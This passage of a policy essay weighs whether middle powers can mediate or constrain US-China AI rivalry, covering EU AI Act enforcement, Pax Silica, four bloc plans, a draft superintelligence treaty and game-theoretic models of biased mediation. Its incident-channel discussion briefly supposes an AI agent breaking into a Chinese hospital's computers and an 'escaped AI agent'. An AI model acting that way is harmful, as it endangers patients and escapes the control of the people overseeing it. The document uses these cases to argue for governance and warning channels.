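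The leaders of Britain and Japan took part, as did Bessent, but Al Bayan's *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* names only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands as signatories. All but France had signed the September text. Al Bayan also notes that nobody on the list of participants officially represented the EU. A bloc that needs Europe's market behind it will have trouble if Paris and Brussels lead separate efforts.

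### The European Union as regulator and go-between

The EU is the only member of the September group that can already compel a frontier developer to act. Its AI Act has imposed duties on makers of general-purpose models since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The law presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The maker must then test it for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents.

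Enforcement can proceed in stages. The Commission's AI Office can ask a company for documents and information. If the answers are inadequate, it can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can demand access to the model, including its source code. The Commission can then require the company to reduce a risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. It can also fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with an annual turnover of $50 billion could owe up to $1.5 billion.

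These powers partly solve the problem of access that a broker faces. Singapore needs an American laboratory's permission to look inside a model, but the EU can require access, and it can put the same questions to Alibaba as to OpenAI. No other third party has comparable legal authority over both countries' companies. If the AI Office examined leading models from both countries using the same method and published what it could, officials in Washington and Beijing would have evidence that neither government had produced.

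The evidence would have large gaps. The Act covers models that companies place on the European market. It excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and generally exempts research until a product reaches the market. It therefore largely leaves out the models that worry the rivals most, which are military models and those still in the laboratory. Confidentiality rules would also stop the AI Office from sharing its file on an American model with the Chinese government. At most, the Office could announce that the model had passed, and China would have to trust the announcement.

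The reach of the EU's AI rules is also uneven in practice. The big American developers earn a lot in Europe and have staff and bank accounts there. Most signed the EU's voluntary code of practice in 2025, although Meta refused. Chinese developers often publish their models' weights for anyone to download, and a company that sells almost nothing in Europe has little reason to fear a European fine. Applying the same rules to everyone could therefore produce many more cases against American companies than Chinese ones. The US government already resents EU technology law. In December 2025 it barred Thierry Breton, a former European commissioner who had championed the EU's rules for online platforms, from entering the United States.

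The EU would have difficulty both regulating these companies and carrying messages between their governments. Having the AI Office enforce the law while the EU's diplomats talk would not fully separate the two jobs, because the EU's foreign policy chief is also a vice-president of the Commission, which imposes the fines. American officials would naturally raise a pending case in any talks on other subjects. A company would also tell the AI Office as little as the law allowed if it thought its answers might later come up in diplomacy with Beijing.

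A more modest role looks feasible for the EU, which could offer the United States and China its incident-reporting form as a draft for their incident channel. Makers of the riskiest models must already report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office, so the EU will learn which incidents companies report, how soon, and in how much detail. The two countries could copy the form without giving the EU any part in running the channel.

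### Pax Silica and the claim to independence

Chinese officials have another reason to doubt that the EU stands apart from Washington. In late June 2026 the EU joined Pax Silica, the American-led group that tries to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to data centres and models. France at first opposed joining. The group's 24 signatories include Japan and South Korea, so most countries with strong positions in the chip industry now belong to a group convened by the United States.

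One benefit of membership is a shared supply chain, which would make European factories less vulnerable to China's export controls on minerals. Joining does not repeal the AI Act or stop the Commission from fining an American company. But one of the group's purposes is to reduce dependence on China, and at the Security Council Fu Cong attacked "exclusive small circles" in technology that force countries to pick sides.

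A leaked draft of a US State Department letter raises the question of whether middle powers could belong to both Pax Silica and an independent bloc. According to Brookings, the draft, which Reuters reported on 14 August, was addressed to the 35 signatories of a separate American statement on AI. It says that signing Pax Silica is incompatible with joining "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The likely target was China's World AI Cooperation Organization, launched in July, which Kazakhstan had joined while also signing Pax Silica. But the draft does not name China, and its wording is broad enough to cover a bloc of European countries, Japan and South Korea. Nobody outside the US government seems to know whether the department meant to send it. If Washington enforced such a rule, the EU would have to choose between Pax Silica and any bloc that American officials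 saw as a competitor.

### Four plans for using joint weight

Proposals for middle powers to act as a bloc differ widely in what the bloc would do, and most are not mainly about easing the rivalry between the United States and China.

Brookings wants middle powers to have enough technology of their own that a decision in Washington or Beijing cannot paralyse them. It cites an American export-control directive from June 2026 that required Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company could not check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone until the government lifted the controls. Under what Brookings calls modular sovereignty, countries would share the expensive parts, such as computing centres and large training runs, and each would keep control of how it used them. They would concentrate on AI for factories,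 power grids and hospitals, where customers care about who controls a system as well as what it costs.

The plan is strongest on organisation. Governments would commit a fixed share of their purchases to the project, members would get access in proportion to their contributions, and the main decisions would need a supermajority, so no single member could block them. Brookings contrasts Airbus, which had a company, a budget and binding orders from airlines, with Gaia-X, a European cloud project that had little more than a standards association. It suggests starting with Noetra, a Japanese programme to build AI for robots, but Noetra plans to use about 27,500 Nvidia processors, so even the main project of an independent bloc would need American chips.

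Brookings also rejects coercion. It lists the machines and materials that American companies cannot easily do without, then argues that middle powers should not use them to apply pressure, because this would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It expects mutual dependence to make everyone more restrained. But this only works if Washington believes that a cut-off is possible, even though the plan's members would promise not to threaten one.

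The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, is more ambitious about technology. Its *Capability club* proposes that the EU lead a group in joint research towards frontier AI, which might include Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Europeans would let other members use the gigafactories in return for money and access to those members' computing centres. The club would later offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese systems. It would leave rules until afterwards, because most middle powers currently care more about innovation than regulation.

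That is a realistic reading of Tokyo and New Delhi, but ECFR's plan could make the race worse. A successful club would add a team, and in the model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra teams can raise the danger. ECFR could reply that the club would be years behind and would put little pressure on the leaders. The club might also be more careful than its competitors, but a plan that postpones governance does nothing to ensure this. The French presidency's *Paris call for European technological and industrial leaders* (Élysée, 2026), published on 2 December, announced a related project called EFAI, a public-private initiative to advance European research on "sovereign" AI.

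Chatham House is the least committed to a bloc. It offers middle powers four paths: specialise in one part of the supply chain, align with a great power, share resources with other countries, or hedge by buying from several suppliers. It argues that sharing works best when members face the same threat, trust each other and can punish those that don't cooperate. A few Nordic or Gulf states may therefore coordinate more easily than the whole EU, where most members still depend on American cloud companies. This seems right, but a small group also has less to bargain with.

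Alex Amadori, Gabriel Alfour, Andrea Miotti and Eva Behrens take a much harsher line in *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence* (2025). By superintelligence they mean AI that far exceeds human abilities. They argue that middle powers lose whoever wins the race, since people could lose control of the system altogether, and if they kept control the winner could dominate everyone else. So middle powers should form an agreement to stop anyone from building it, without waiting for the United States or China to join. Its measures escalate:

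- Members control exports of AI hardware and software to countries outside the agreement, and restrict imports of AI services from them.
- If a country continues dangerous research, penalties rise automatically, from tighter export controls to broad economic sanctions.
- In the most extreme cases, members treat the research as an imminent threat comparable to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence.

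This is the only one of the four plans that uses the members' combined influence directly against the race. Automatic penalties address an obvious weakness of any bloc, which is that each member will want others to pay for the sanctions. However, the members would first have to agree that a country had crossed the line, which would mean establishing facts about secret work in states that had not let them in. The last step is also legally doubtful. The UN Charter recognises self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and while states disagree about how far this covers attacks that have not begun, few would accept that training a model qualifies.

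A threat of force against a laboratory in a nuclear-armed state could also start the kind of crisis that intermediaries are supposed to prevent. Someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone may think this risk worth taking. Most governments do not expect that, and the September signatories chose much milder language.

### Can a bloc press both sides and still mediate?

The EU has some experience of mediating with a country while imposing sanctions on it. It placed an embargo on Iranian oil in 2012, while its foreign policy chief was leading talks on Iran's nuclear programme for six world powers. Those talks produced an agreement in 2015. In 2021, when Iran refused to meet the Americans directly, an EU official carried proposals between the two delegations in Vienna. The sanctions did not disqualify the EU from this role, and its ability to lift them gave it something to offer. But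 a country's tolerance for negotiating with those who sanction it can end. After Britain, France and Germany brought back UN sanctions in September 2025, Iran's foreign minister said there was hardly any reason left to negotiate with them.

Iran was much weaker than the countries pressing it, and the EU was pressing only one side. A middle-power bloc would have to press two stronger states at once, and its main levers would not hurt them equally. American companies have far more to lose in the European market than Chinese companies do. ASML has never been able to ship its best machines to China, so withholding those would mostly hurt American chip designers, who rely on Taiwanese factories that use them. The bloc could also stop selling China older machines, which would reduce the imbalance a little. Otherwise, applying the same rule to both countries would hurt the United States more, and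 Trump's officials would very likely call it a gift to Beijing.

A division of labour might work better. A core of countries with large markets could insist on tests and incident reports, while others stayed outside that group and hosted talks. Switzerland, for example, is not on the September list. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Britain did not sign either, and that its prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants to broker a global AI agreement when Britain chairs the G20. Staying off the list may make that easier, although Beijing is unlikely to see a close American ally as neutral.

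Singapore is trying to act with other middle powers while still working with both the United States and China. Wong signed the Call for Control, and two months later he was still working with both great powers. Signing evidently did little harm to those relationships, but it also committed him to little. Maintaining them would be harder if the signatories made testing compulsory and Singapore had to bar an American or Chinese model whose maker had refused it.

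## The view that only Washington and Beijing can settle it

Plans for brokers and blocs assume that outsiders can influence how the United States and China build AI. Sceptics doubt this because middle powers may lack leverage over the leading laboratories, the two governments can already talk to each other directly, and a treaty with more parties may take longer to negotiate and achieve less.

### Too little leverage over the laboratories

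In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Anton Leicht criticises a strategy he thinks is common among AI safety groups. These groups believe the worst risks arise while companies are developing frontier models. Since those companies are American and Chinese, the groups try to use other countries to pressure them. They lobby for strict laws in Europe, seek signatories for a treaty, or look for threats that could extract concessions from Washington.

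Leicht considers all of these levers weak. He expects developers to comply with the EU's AI rules only until a provision becomes burdensome. A company can then ask the US administration for help, and European governments have good reason to fear American retaliation. He suspects that most of the people who decide AI policy have never heard of the 2025 call for international "red lines" on AI. He praises Amadori and colleagues for being honest about what stopping superintelligence from outside would take, but he thinks their plan gives middle powers no way to back out gradually and that each could gain a lot by defecting.

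He also thinks the chance for this kind of influence has passed. A law with effects abroad works best when few politicians are paying attention, because companies adapt before anyone organises against it. The EU's data protection law succeeded this way, but AI is now too prominent for a repeat. The attempts also do some damage. American safety advocates have to answer the charge that they want to import European regulation, and European advocates lose influence with their own governments when they oppose new computing centres for fear of adding a competitor to the race.

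Leicht would rather have middle powers look after themselves. They could fund defences against criminals and terrorists who use AI, perhaps as part of Europe's rearmament. They also need an economic plan, because Portugal, for example, couldn't easily tax American AI companies to support Portuguese workers replaced by their systems. He and Dean Ball argue that the race middle powers can win is to adapt frontier AI to their governments and economies (Leicht and Ball 2026, *The Race Worth Winning*).

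In *The trouble with the middle powers project* (The Straits Times, 2026), the columnist Gideon Rachman argues that smaller nations are already dangerously dependent, and that American and Chinese dominance of AI will make this worse. If he is right, a bloc will become harder to form and sustain, since each year its members will have more to lose from a quarrel with a great power. *This moment in history & role of middle powers*, a Hindustan Times opinion article on middle powers in general, adds that such a diverse group is unlikely to share a set of interests.

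Leicht concedes that countries with a strong position in the chip supply chain have "real leverage". He calls using it economically suicidal, but thinks a government might do so if its next few years go badly enough. Siyi Liu (2026) is more hopeful. In *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions*, she argues that middle powers can gain influence by forming partnerships around complementary strengths, without trying to become independent in AI. Their diverse interests would then be less of a problem, because a partnership on one subject needs only a few willing members.

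Many of an intermediary's jobs require no leverage. Singapore can host a meeting or draft a definition of an AI incident without being able to hurt the United States. Leicht's argument is strong against outsiders who want to force the great powers to slow down, but it hardly applies to those who offer a service that both might want. Still, a broker without leverage cannot change the mind of a government that prefers to keep racing.

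Leicht himself thinks the great powers can't ignore other countries. In *The Awareness Gap*, he warns that countries that fall behind might accept Chinese infrastructure on ruinous terms, block exports of chipmaking machines or even sabotage data centres. A settlement between Washington and Beijing would therefore depend partly on governments that had no say in it.

### What twenty governments have put into law

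If middle powers have leverage over developers, some of it should appear in their laws. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* discusses Leicht's argument directly and is a useful check on it. The paper covers twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, Japan, India, Kenya, Peru and Taiwan.

Between 8 June and 30 July 2026, five researchers searched official sources for laws, guidance, strategies and bills that apply to general-purpose AI. They recorded individual provisions in four areas:

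- assessing risks to a whole sector or society;
- evaluating models or verifying claims about them;
- prohibiting particular uses or capabilities, and detecting breaches;
- reporting serious incidents.

Where a complete search found nothing, they recorded the absence as a finding. AI tools helped extract much of the text, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction.

Sixteen of the twenty address at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions are in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea have binding, economy-wide rules in force for companies that provide general-purpose models. EU law also applies in France and Germany, which the study counts separately, so such rules cover four of the twenty. Some other binding rules apply to different groups, such as Brazil's rules for courts that use AI and for distributors of synthetic campaign material.

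Even the Korean rules may require less than they seem to. According to the study's abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU has a binding requirement for developers to evaluate their models, but a later section lists Article 30 of Korea's AI law as one. No binding rule in force outside the EU requires providers to report serious AI incidents. Eleven jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the EU's AI Office has the power to act on its findings. Britain's AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to submit.

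These results support Leicht's view that most middle powers do not constrain developers, but they don't show that middle powers couldn't. Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria have drafted bills with mandatory duties for providers, although none has passed and two Chilean experts expected Chile's bill to go no further in its present form. The study also measures what official texts require, which can differ from how companies behave. A Japanese expert told the researchers that companies understand guidance from a ministry to mean "obey". The researchers also based their categories partly on EU law, which they acknowledge helps to explain the EU's high coverage.

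It is also unclear how much strict rules in one market change the models themselves. A developer could sell the same model everywhere and give European regulators more paperwork. But the safety measures in the EU's code of practice apply to the model, so making a separate version for each market might cost more than using the European standard worldwide. The study cites researchers on both sides. Even if Europe gets only the paperwork, those documents would provide evidence about American models that did not come from the US government.

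The researchers argue that governments can close gaps in their own laws before agreeing internationally on what to prohibit. Britain, for instance, could require incident reports now, without American agreement. Leicht would predict trouble as soon as an American company found the duty expensive. The Commission gained its power to fine providers of general-purpose models only in August 2026, after he wrote, and a serious case against an American company would test his prediction.

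### Four futures, and what a middle power could do in each

The value of a middle power's leverage also depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (2026), by Sam Winter-Levy and two colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, describes four scenarios. They differ in the speed of progress at the frontier and in the size of the "frontier premium", the paper's term for the gap in ability between the leading models and free or cheap ones.

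In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. A few companies learn to stop others from copying their models, and the United States keeps its lead in chips. Washington can then restrict access and has reason to, especially once models have serious cyber and military uses. Some allied government agencies might keep access, but the public would lose it. Winter-Levy and his colleagues think the best option for some middle powers is to control something in the supply chain that the Americans need.

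The names of the other scenarios suggest how they differ. In "Tiered Access", the gap is presumably still large but progress is slower, so governments have more time to bargain for a place in a higher tier. Where the gap is small, a refusal from Washington matters less because a country can use a cheaper model that is nearly as good. Its main task is then to adopt AI, which it could do at a reasonable pace in "Adopt for Advantage". "Transform or Die" implies that slow adopters would suffer badly.

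The Carnegie researchers conclude that control of a chokepoint is valuable in almost every future, and most valuable in those that are worst for middle powers. This is more encouraging than Leicht's critique, but the researchers mainly want countries to use the leverage to keep their own access. A government that used it to obtain safety tests might have little left to bargain with when Washington next restricted a model.

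The scenarios also raise a problem for the view that the United States and China can settle everything between them. In Chokepoint World, the gap between American and Chinese systems grows rapidly, so the United States may see less need to bargain with China. If the gap between the best models and cheap ones is small, companies in many countries may soon build something as dangerous as today's best models, and a deal between two governments would not cover them. A two-power settlement makes most sense when both countries are close to the frontier and everyone else is well behind.

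### Direct talks and their limits

Even an influential middle power might have no role if Washington and Beijing can talk to each other, as they did to arrange their dialogue and incident channel. Direct contact is also faster and more private. If an American company's AI agent broke into a Chinese hospital's computers, an American official could explain to Chinese officials what the agent was doing and how to stop it. Sending the message through New Delhi would take longer, might garble the technical details, and would reveal the accident to a third government.

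But either side can cut off contact. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China cancelled three sets of talks between the two militaries. The following February, the US Secretary of State, Antony Blinken, postponed a trip to Beijing because a Chinese balloon had entered American airspace. After the Americans shot it down, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. The two presidents did not agree to restore military contacts until November 2023. In July 2024, China suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American weapons sales to Taiwan.

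An incident channel would be most useful when relations are at their worst, which is also when a government is most tempted to punish the other side by closing it. An intermediary could provide a spare channel. Beijing could receive a warning about an escaped AI agent through Singapore while publicly refusing to speak to the Pentagon. However, the two countries kept their embassies open throughout these disputes, so they always had some way to send a message. The spare channel would need to offer something an embassy could not, such as engineers on call who could understand the warning and help confirm it.

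Direct talks can also produce very little. Rachman is as unimpressed by the Shenzhen summit, where Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi, as he is by middle powers, and writes in The Straits Times that "Nothing of significance was agreed." Alex Capri is doubtful because he thinks both great powers put national advantage ahead of AI safety, with Washington trying to make American technology dominant worldwide and Beijing using the UN to promote Chinese standards and companies. If he is right, the two could reach a deal that suited them both but left out risks that mostly affect other countries, such as AI-assisted crime in places with weak defences. Other governments can put these risks on the agenda, even if they can't force a decision.

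### Why a draft treaty starts with two governments

More parties can also make an agreement harder to reach and to change. If every member must approve a change, and each independently has a 90% chance of doing so, the chance that all approve is 81% with two members, about 35% with ten and about 12% with twenty. These figures are too pessimistic because governments often follow their allies, but unanimity still gets harder to reach with every new member. Negotiators may then weaken the text until nobody objects.

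This is one reason Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put the United States and China in charge. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that wants to stop the development of superintelligence. Their draft would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations. Outside monitored facilities, it would also ban clusters more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 chips, which were together worth about $500,000 in 2025. A cluster of that size running at half its peak speed would take about four years to reach the training limit.

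Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, an Executive Council would govern, with the United States and China as its first two members. It could make new decisions only by consensus. It would appoint a director-general, approve special inspections and set the budget, and each member could veto the decisions of a technical body that ran the system from day to day. Scher and colleagues would start with two members mainly because no agreement could work without both countries, and because a smaller group can approve changes faster in response to new technology. The director-general could change some limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days without the Council's approval.

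Other countries would join as parties, apply the same limits at home and help to find chips. The Council could invite some of them to its debates and share sensitive information with them, but they would have no vote. It could also admit new members, probably states with great power or particular leverage over AI. Parties would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site for any training run above 10^22 operations, which sixteen H100s could reach in about two weeks. If Kenya joined as a party, a Chinese inspector could stop a laboratory's training run in Nairobi by refusing to sign, and Kenya would have no vote on the rule.

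The draft also depends on other countries. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the two countries paused, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The agreement therefore eventually needs nearly every country, and it needs Taiwan from the start because Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips. They suggest a special arrangement like the one that lets international inspectors into Taiwan's nuclear facilities, although Taiwan is not a party to the nuclear treaty. The technical body would also be a kind of intermediary, since its own staff would examine declared training runs and share information with both powers.

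The historical evidence that fewer parties reach agreement faster is also weaker than a count of the parties would suggest. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START treaty on nuclear weapons alone, and it still took them nine years of intermittent talks. Larger bodies can also act quickly if they vote. In 2006 the 35-member board of the International Atomic Energy Agency voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the UN Security Council. But neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to let other countries outvote it on its own AI programme. A workable compromise might have the two powers agree on the hardest limits, while other governments help to write the rules that they must apply at home.

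### Whether anyone could stay neutral

A great power could also make it too difficult to stay neutral by giving chips or models only to countries that take its side. The Biden administration's abandoned scheme for rationing chips divided countries into three tiers, with India in the second and EU members split between tiers. In *The Awareness Gap*, Leicht suggests that later rules could cover where companies may store a model's weights and who may use frontier models over the internet. If much of the world's economy ran on American models, Washington could demand a lot in return for continued access. It might ask a country to leave China's AI organisation, for example, as the leaked State Department letter implied.

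If a would-be broker such as Singapore accepted American conditions to keep its access to chips and models, Beijing would have less reason to trust it. If it refused, its experts might not have the technology they needed to understand what they were supposed to judge.

Daniel Drezner's *The Middle Power Dilemma?* gives an example from outside AI. Trump threatened to bomb Oman during the American and Israeli war with Iran, despite Oman's long record of quiet mediation in the Middle East. Drezner also quotes the political scientist Michael Beckley, who thinks middle powers had more room to maneuver during the Cold War, when the superpowers rewarded loyalty with aid and access to their markets. Today, Beckley argues, the United States and China are competing for control of a single world economy and have more ways to pressure the countries in between. The Indian politician Manish Tewari, in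 *Middle Powers In The Fourth Industrial Era*, agrees that middle powers depend on an order they "critique but cannot mould", but he sees this dependence as a reason for them to cooperate more.

A government that gave up its neutrality in return for access to frontier models could still lose that access suddenly. In June 2026, Washington cut foreigners off from Anthropic's Mythos model. Less than two weeks earlier, according to Winter-Levy and his colleagues, the company had extended access to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries. The order covered close allies as well as neutral countries.

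Conditions on access also work only if a country has no good alternative, such as a freely available Chinese model. American pressure would therefore be most effective in Chokepoint World. Pressure could also hurt Washington by pushing countries towards Chinese suppliers. A state with something valuable to offer can negotiate. According to Leicht, the Trump administration dropped Biden's chip rules mainly because they stood in the way of a deal with the United Arab Emirates.

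Washington and Beijing can each treat an institute differently from the country that hosts it. If both wanted a credible third party to check their claims, they could exempt one testing institute from their restrictions, even during disputes with its host government. They would have to make the exemption hard to revoke, so that the institute could publish an unwelcome result without losing its access.

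## Does a mediator have to be impartial?

A state that has given up its neutrality might still make a good mediator, though many people assume otherwise. Oran Young, a political scientist, wrote in 1967 that the two sides must see a third party as having nothing to gain from helping either of them. Saadia Touval replied in 1975 that partial mediators can mediate well. Scholars have since studied the question using game theory and the records of hundreds of disputes. They still disagree, partly because they define bias differently and partly because mediators do several jobs.

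### Why rivals fail to settle

Conflict harms both sides, so there should usually be a deal that both prefer to fighting. Suppose two states want something worth 100 to each. Each would win a fight half the time, and each would lose 20 by fighting, win or lose. Each therefore expects 30 from a fight, and both would be better off with any division that gives each more than 30. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, James Fearon (1995) asked why rational leaders would miss such a deal and found essentially two reasons.

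A government has private information about how much it would endure in a conflict, and it has a reason to exaggerate. Even if Beijing were privately willing to accept tighter American chip controls, it would gain by threatening to retaliate. American officials know this, so they discount Chinese threats, including sincere ones.

The other reason is that governments cannot always commit to keeping a promise. If the United States and China agreed to slow down their AI programmes, each might expect the other to break the agreement once it was ahead, and no court could prevent that. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's reasons to AI and treats this one as the more dangerous. A state that expects its rival to dominate it after building superintelligence has a motive to attack first.

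A mediator who can only talk may help when governments hold private information. She can't make a government's promise binding, but she may know whether it intends to keep the promise.

### Why a peacemaker may have no credibility

In *Which Side Are You On?* (2003), Andrew Kydd studied one of a mediator's tasks, telling one side how determined the other is. He called a mediator biased towards Power A if it prefers the terms that A prefers, and unbiased if it is indifferent to the terms and only wants to avoid a conflict. Kydd concluded that A should believe the biased mediator and ignore the unbiased one.

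An invented example shows why. Power A can make a large or a modest demand of its rival. The modest demand is worth 0.5 to A, and the rival always accepts it. The large demand is worth 0.7 to A if the rival accepts and 0.3 if the rival fights. A resolved rival always fights the large demand, while a weak rival fights it 10% of the time. A thinks there is a 60% chance that the rival is weak.

Without advice, A expects the rival to accept the large demand with probability 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54 and to fight with probability 0.46. The large demand is therefore worth 0.54 × 0.7 + 0.46 × 0.3 = 0.516. This is slightly more than 0.5, so A makes the large demand and runs a 46% risk of conflict for a gain of 0.016.

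A would do much better if it knew which rival it faced. The large demand is worth 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.66 against a weak rival but only 0.3 against a resolved one, so A would make the modest demand if the rival were resolved. The chance of conflict would fall to 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06, and A's expected payoff would rise to 0.596.

Suppose a mediator knows whether the rival is weak, and cares only about peace. If A believes her, saying "weak" leads A to make the large demand, with a 10% chance of conflict, while saying "resolved" leads A to make the modest demand, with no conflict. She will therefore say "resolved" whatever she knows. A can work this out, so it learns nothing from her and makes the large demand anyway, and the chance of conflict stays at 0.46.

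A different mediator shares A's payoff but loses a further k if there is a conflict. When the rival is weak, she gets 0.66 − 0.1k from telling the truth and 0.5 from saying "resolved", so she prefers the truth as long as k is below 1.6. When the rival is resolved, she gets 0.5 from the truth and only 0.3 − k from a lie, so she is honest again. A can therefore believe her, and the chance of conflict falls to 0.06. The limit on k is fairly loose, since A itself loses 0.4 if the rival fights the large demand instead of accepting it, and the mediator's extra loss can be almost four times that.

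A mediator who favours the rival is as hard to believe as the peacemaker. The rival benefits when the other side demands less, so a mediator who favours it would always say it was "resolved". Kydd uses this to explain why Argentina's generals ignored the American secretary of state, Alexander Haig, when he warned them in 1982 that Britain would fight for the Falklands. Haig was right, but he sympathised with the British. In 1999, by contrast, Serbia's leader accepted NATO's terms over Kosovo after an envoy from Russia, which leaned towards Serbia, told him to take the threat of a ground invasion seriously.

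Bias can also be too strong. A mediator who was "more royalist than the king", in Kydd's words, and cared much more about A's gains than about avoiding conflict might encourage A to make the large demand even of a resolved rival.

The example assumes that the mediator knows whether the rival is weak. If she were right only 80% of the time, the large demand would lead to conflict about 23% of the time when she believed the rival to be weak, and she would admit that belief only if k were below 0.475. The overall chance of conflict would fall to 0.128 at best. Doubt makes it harder for her to be honest because encouraging A is more likely to lead to conflict.

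### Where the mediator's knowledge comes from

Kydd assumed that the mediator had some information of her own. If she had to ask the rival whether it was willing to fight, a weak rival would say yes, hoping she would pass this on. Mark Fey and Kristopher Ramsay (2010), in *When Is Shuttle Diplomacy Worth the Commute?*, proved a general version of this point. They considered crises in which each side is unsure how bad the other would find a conflict, and either can reject a settlement and fight. Whichever side she favours, a mediator who learns only from the two sides, and who cannot reward or punish them, makes no outcome possible that they couldn't have reached by talking directly.

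So a biased mediator also needs her own sources, such as spies, diplomats or companies that do business in the rival country. Kydd points out that this makes good mediators rare. People close to one side often know little about the other, and people who know the other side well may have come to sympathise with it.

*Mediation and Peace* (Johannes Hörner, Massimo Morelli and Francesco Squintani, 2015) gives more reason for optimism about impartial mediators. In its model, a mediator who favours neither side and has no independent information can still do better than direct talks. The main difference from Fey and Ramsay is that each side is uncertain about the other's strength rather than its cost of fighting. A side's cost of fighting affects only its own payoff, whereas its strength also affects what the other side can expect from a fight.

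The mediator hears each side in private and then proposes a division that either can refuse. Suppose a conflict would destroy a fifth of what is at stake, a strong side beats a weak one three times in four, and each side has a 40% chance of being strong. A strong side then expects 0.6 from fighting a weak one and 0.4 from fighting an equal. Solving the model for these invented figures gives the mediator the following plan:

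- If both sides say they are weak, she proposes an equal split.
- If only one says it is strong, she offers it 60% three times in four and an equal split otherwise.
- If both say they are strong, she proposes an equal split 37.5% of the time. Otherwise she gives up, and they fight.

A strong side offered half can't tell whether its rival is weak. The odds are even, so fighting is also worth half on average, and the strong side has no reason to refuse. A weak side is willing to admit its weakness because the mediator may conceal it, and because falsely claiming strength could lead to a fight. The chance of conflict is 10%. With the same figures, it is about 13% in the best version of the direct talks that Hörner and colleagues use for comparison, where each side announces its strength to the other.

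The plan works only if the mediator really will give up. If both sides expect her to keep looking for a deal no matter what they tell her, a weak side can safely pretend to be strong. Hörner and colleagues say mediation may then be no better than direct talks.

Washington and Beijing are probably uncertain about each other's strength and resolve. Chinese officials, for example, may not know how capable an unreleased American model is or how much economic damage Washington would accept to protect its lead. Confidential talks look more promising for reducing uncertainty about strength, because a government might tell a discreet mediator that its best model was a year behind but would never tell its rival.

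### Vouching for each side to the other

A mediator may instead have to persuade each side that the other will keep an agreement. Kydd had earlier found that bias helps a mediator convey one side's resolve to the other, but concluded in *The Honest Broker* (2005) that it makes trust harder to build.

In this model, each side decides whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. A side does worst if it cooperates while the other defects. A trustworthy government prefers mutual cooperation to cheating, and an untrustworthy one prefers to cheat. A treaty limiting the size of training runs would have this structure, since a government might gladly comply if its rival did, but would lose badly if the rival secretly trained a larger model.

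The mediator knows something about each side's past behaviour and tells the other side about it in private. If she only wants an agreement, she will call both of them trustworthy whatever she knows. If she favours the United States, she will tell Beijing that Washington is trustworthy even when she doubts it, because she doesn't mind if Washington cheats. Beijing therefore couldn't believe what she says about Washington, though Washington could still believe what she says about Beijing. To be honest with both, she must prefer no agreement to one in which either side cheats.

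A mediator who wants a compromise, and who would dislike a victory by either side, could have this preference. But if she is too afraid of conflict, she will again vouch for everybody. Kydd also shows that a good reputation can make up for some bias, because a mediator has a reason to be careful if nobody will hire her again after she vouches for a cheat. Still, he concludes that "unbiased mediators make the best trustbuilders".

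An unbiased mediator here is one who wants terms in the middle, whereas in 2003 the term meant one who did not care about the terms. Kydd thinks a similar difference explains why other scholars seemed to contradict him. Robert Rauchhaus found that neutral mediators can be credible about resolve, but he called mediators neutral if their preferred outcome lay between the two settlements on offer. Alastair Smith and Allan Stam found that biased mediators are not credible about military power. But their biased mediator did not care about the cost of war, so they did not test Kydd's case of a mediator who favours a side but also wants to avoid war. All of them agree that a mediator who only wants peace will be ineffective when she has to pass on her own information.

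More recent theorists have not settled the disagreement. *Biased Mediation* finds that the parties will accept a mediator whose bias is not too great, and that she can then be as effective as an unbiased one. Andrés Salamanca (2023), in *Biased Mediators in Conflict Resolution*, still calls impartiality one of the most disputed questions in the field. In his model, the best design depends on how far the parties' interests conflict and how much they gain by misrepresenting what they know.

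### What the records of past disputes can show

Third parties mediated 30% of international crises between 1918 and 2001, and 46% of those after 1990, according to a count cited by Hörner and colleagues. Some of the statistical results are encouraging. William Dixon studied interstate disputes since the Second World War (640 by Kydd's account, 688 by Fey and Ramsay's) and found that mediation was associated with peaceful settlement. Barbara Walter found that governments and rebels in civil wars were 39% more likely to bargain successfully if they had a mediator.

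These studies compare having a mediator with not having one. To test for bias, researchers have to compare mediators with each other, and there the results conflict. Kydd cites two that support him:

- Christopher Gelpi examined mediation by state leaders in crises from 1918 to 1988. The side that had started the crisis did worse when it was allied with the mediator, as it should if friends are better at persuading each other to make concessions. But many of these mediators were great powers, and Kydd admits that they may have used threats and rewards.
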